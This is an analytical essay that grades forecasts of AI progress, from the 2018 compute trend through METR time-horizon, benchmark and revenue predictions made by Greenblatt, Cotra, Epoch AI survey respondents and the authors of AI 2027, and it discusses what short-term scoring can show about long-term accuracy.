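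A forecaster could have predicted this by calculating the cost. Even if computing got 30% cheaper every year, 11.5-fold annual growth would multiply the cost of the largest run by eight each year, so a $1 million run would become a $1 trillion run in less than seven years. Much of the early growth had also come from increasing the number of chips from a few to hundreds or thousands, which researchers could do quickly only because they started with so few.

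OpenAI's trend was in compute, which is an input, and AI kept improving after the trend broke. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, when compute was already growing more slowly than OpenAI's trend. Concluding that fast progress had ended with the trend would have been a worse mistake than extending the trend.

### Predicting benchmark scores

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) fitted curves relating compute to scores for smaller models, then used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. Predictions of the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language problems, were off by an average of six percentage points. Predictions for individual tasks were off by an average of 18 points. Errors on single tasks partly cancel out in an average, which is a good reason to extrapolate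 broad indices instead of single tests.

Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted a model's general rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. After checking the method on past models, they forecast that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They warned that this might be too low because the method did not account for recent gains from letting models reason for longer. The best score turned out to be 80.9%, so the forecast was too high.

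A survey of 421 people covered the same year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score, end of 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
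| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters predicted scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath well, though the RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, they made almost the same error as Pimpale and colleagues, so a formal extrapolation did no better than the crowd. Some forecasters had argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve.

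Forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Based on the reasons forecasters gave, Epoch AI thinks some relied on a feeling that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But tripling even the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than a quarter of the error. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as they thought it had before, but it grew 4.8-fold. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology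 as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

### GPT-5 and the fast scenarios of 2025

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year because companies were scaling up both reinforcement learning and pretraining. He thought this might produce a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

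In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Horizons had doubled every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, but the speed-up might have been a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, which would put the horizon at two working weeks around the start of 2028. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

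The fast scenario was too high by a factor of 3.5, but the correction now looks too large. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. If horizons keep doubling about every 110 days, METR's latest estimate, they will reach two weeks in December 2026, a year ahead of Greenblatt's date. In August 2025 he gave only about a 25% chance that horizons at 80% reliability would double every 96 days until 2028. METR's estimate is for 50% reliability, but it is much closer to 96 days than to 170.

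Greenblatt later reversed course in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, putting the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, slightly above his original estimate. A reader of the August post had asked, reasonably in hindsight, whether he was inferring too much from a single model, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible.

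In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread started by tdo (2025), a commenter called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against *AI 2027*'s superexponential model. A graph published with that scenario had shown an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and the commenter couldn't see how any model would get there in time. No model did, and two months after the deadline Claude Opus 4.6 had reached only about 70 minutes.

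The commenter was right about the line on the graph. Eli Lifland replied that the line was a simplified version of the group's model, though he accepted that people could fairly judge the group by it. GPT-5's result is much weaker evidence about superexponential growth in general. With the settings of *AI 2027*'s simpler method, the superexponential and exponential curves are both at about 35 minutes in August 2025, and only at 102 and 87 minutes respectively by February 2026. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 8 to 65 minutes, so the result couldn't be evidence for one curve over the other, though it was weak evidence that the starting doubling time was too short.

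### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was then just under five hours, and METR's long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because she thought progress might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

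Seven weeks later, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally but found the results on individual tasks hard to dismiss. The collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. With ten months of progress still to come, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by then.

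METR's tasks at the time couldn't measure a horizon that long. The November update, as Newsroom America reports, added tasks that would take people far longer, and the exponential trend continued on some abilities. At METR's latest rate, the horizon would double three more times, from 12 hours in February to about 95 hours at the end of December. If it started from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, it would reach 42 hours. The January median was therefore almost certainly too low, probably by about two doublings, and the March guess looks about right.

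Cotra's forecast was off mainly because of the trend it extended. Two weeks later, METR published a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. From the same starting point, that rate gives a time horizon of about 40 hours at the end of the year, which was Cotra's 80th percentile.

Cotra also predicted a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This was almost pure extrapolation, since the best score at the time was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The forecast was five points too low, or about four months of progress at the old rate, though part of the gap could come from changes in the scale as Epoch adds benchmarks.

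The same set of forecasts included ten concrete tasks. Cotra gave five of them about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year, and the other five about 20%. In August, Cotra reviewed them in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026):

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not yet |
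| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not close |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film of festival quality: not yet |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: arguably done |

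Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than predicted. The number of completed tasks is not enough to establish this. If the probabilities were right, AI should complete about four easier tasks and one harder one by December, and by mid-August it had completed roughly three easier tasks and one harder one. The stronger evidence is in mathematics, where AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions. Cotra also notes that tasks that are easy to specify in a forecast tend to be easier for AI.

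### Continuation, judgement and predicted slowdowns

These forecasts used different methods and had different deadlines, so the table compares what each implied for February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. For Cotra's forecast, the table assumes steady growth toward 24 hours. For Greenblatt's, it starts from GPT-5's horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's revised tasks.

| Forecast | Method | Implied horizon, February 2026 |
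|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend | Doubling every 7 months from early 2025 | 3.1 hours |
| Ge and colleagues' plateau | Logistic curve | 4 to 6 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Long-run trend, adjusted upward | 6.5 hours |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Judgement, 170 days per doubling | 7.4 hours |
| METR's recent trend | Doubling every 3 to 5 months from early 2025 | 5 to 14 hours |
| METR's measurement | | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

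The most accurate forecast continued the recent trend, though its range was so wide that almost any result would have fallen within it. METR itself had little confidence in this faster rate at the time. The forecast from the long-run trend was the least accurate. The plateau forecast did slightly better only because Ge and colleagues had nine more months of data.

Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts for other technologies improved when they used more years of data. In AI, the older data made the forecast worse because the rate of progress had changed, though nobody could be sure of that change in early 2025. A forecaster who always follows the last few data points will do well after a real change in the rate of progress, but badly after a year that was fast by chance. Greenblatt's update in August 2025 shows that slow periods carry the same risk, since he took a few slow months as a sign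 of what was coming.

Cotra and Greenblatt both correctly expected faster growth than the seven-month trend, but their forecasts stayed too close to that trend and were too slow. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* made a more accurate forecast. The reader thought reinforcement learning had already produced a faster trend of about four months per doubling, and expected that trend to continue without speeding up again.

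Forecasts of a slowdown have done poorly so far. In the thread on tdo's page, one commenter predicted that models would fall below even the slower trend before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours, but Claude Opus 4.6 was well above that trend. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested in 2025 that the speed-up might be a one-time effect of scaling up reinforcement learning. It argued that if the acceleration stopped soon, it would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year. By late 2026, horizons were more than a year and a half ahead of the seven-month trend. This doesn't refute the argument, because the acceleration didn't stop soon. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expects in 2026 or 2027 hadn't appeared in METR's figures by November, but its forecast covers another year.

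These predictions gave sensible reasons for a slowdown but placed it too soon, as did early forecasts that solar installations or falling birth rates would level off. The 2018 compute trend is the counterexample, because continuing it would have become absurdly expensive within a few years. A forecaster could have used that to put a rough limit on how long the growth would last.

### A short and overlapping record

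The time-horizon forecasts above aren't independent tests. They are all scored against METR's graph, and most of them look too slow because of one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Scoring the same methods in August 2025 would have given a different result. The seven-month trend implied a time horizon of about 1 hour 40 minutes for GPT-5, fairly close to the actual 2 hours 17 minutes, while the fast scenario was badly wrong.

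*AI 2027* shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on when it is scored. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, which also created the scenario, found that OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at about $20 billion, but that AI was speeding up research less than predicted. In November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged this acceleration to be several months ahead of the scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Between the two assessments, the AI Futures Project had moved its own forecasts later and then earlier again.

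Selection bias is also a problem. People remember bold forecasts, and forecasters who grade their own predictions publicly are unlikely to be typical. The 2025 survey recruited mostly through social media and an AI newsletter, and half of its respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Those respondents predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the rest but were about as accurate, so a year of benchmark scores showed almost nothing about whose 2030 forecasts were right.

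Some forecasts are hard to score. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks during 2025, which voided one of the survey's questions. Time horizons became hardest to measure just as they passed the forecasts. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027 (Redwood Research, *What's up with Anthropic predicting*). Those dates are close, but there is no agreed test for whether the forecast has come true. A high score on an index won't be enough to show that it has. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

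Almost none of the longer-term forecasts can be scored yet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They note that forecasts of AGI have moved earlier across several methods. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. Such a large revision in one year suggests that neither date deserves much confidence, but it doesn't show which is more accurate.

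A forecast's accuracy one year ahead is also weak evidence of its accuracy ten years ahead. Doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven gives a result about three times as large after one year, but about 75,000 times as large after ten. And a trend can hold up in every short-term test until its causes change. Someone who checked OpenAI's compute trend in 2017 would have found five years of rapid growth and no sign in the data that the trend was about to end.
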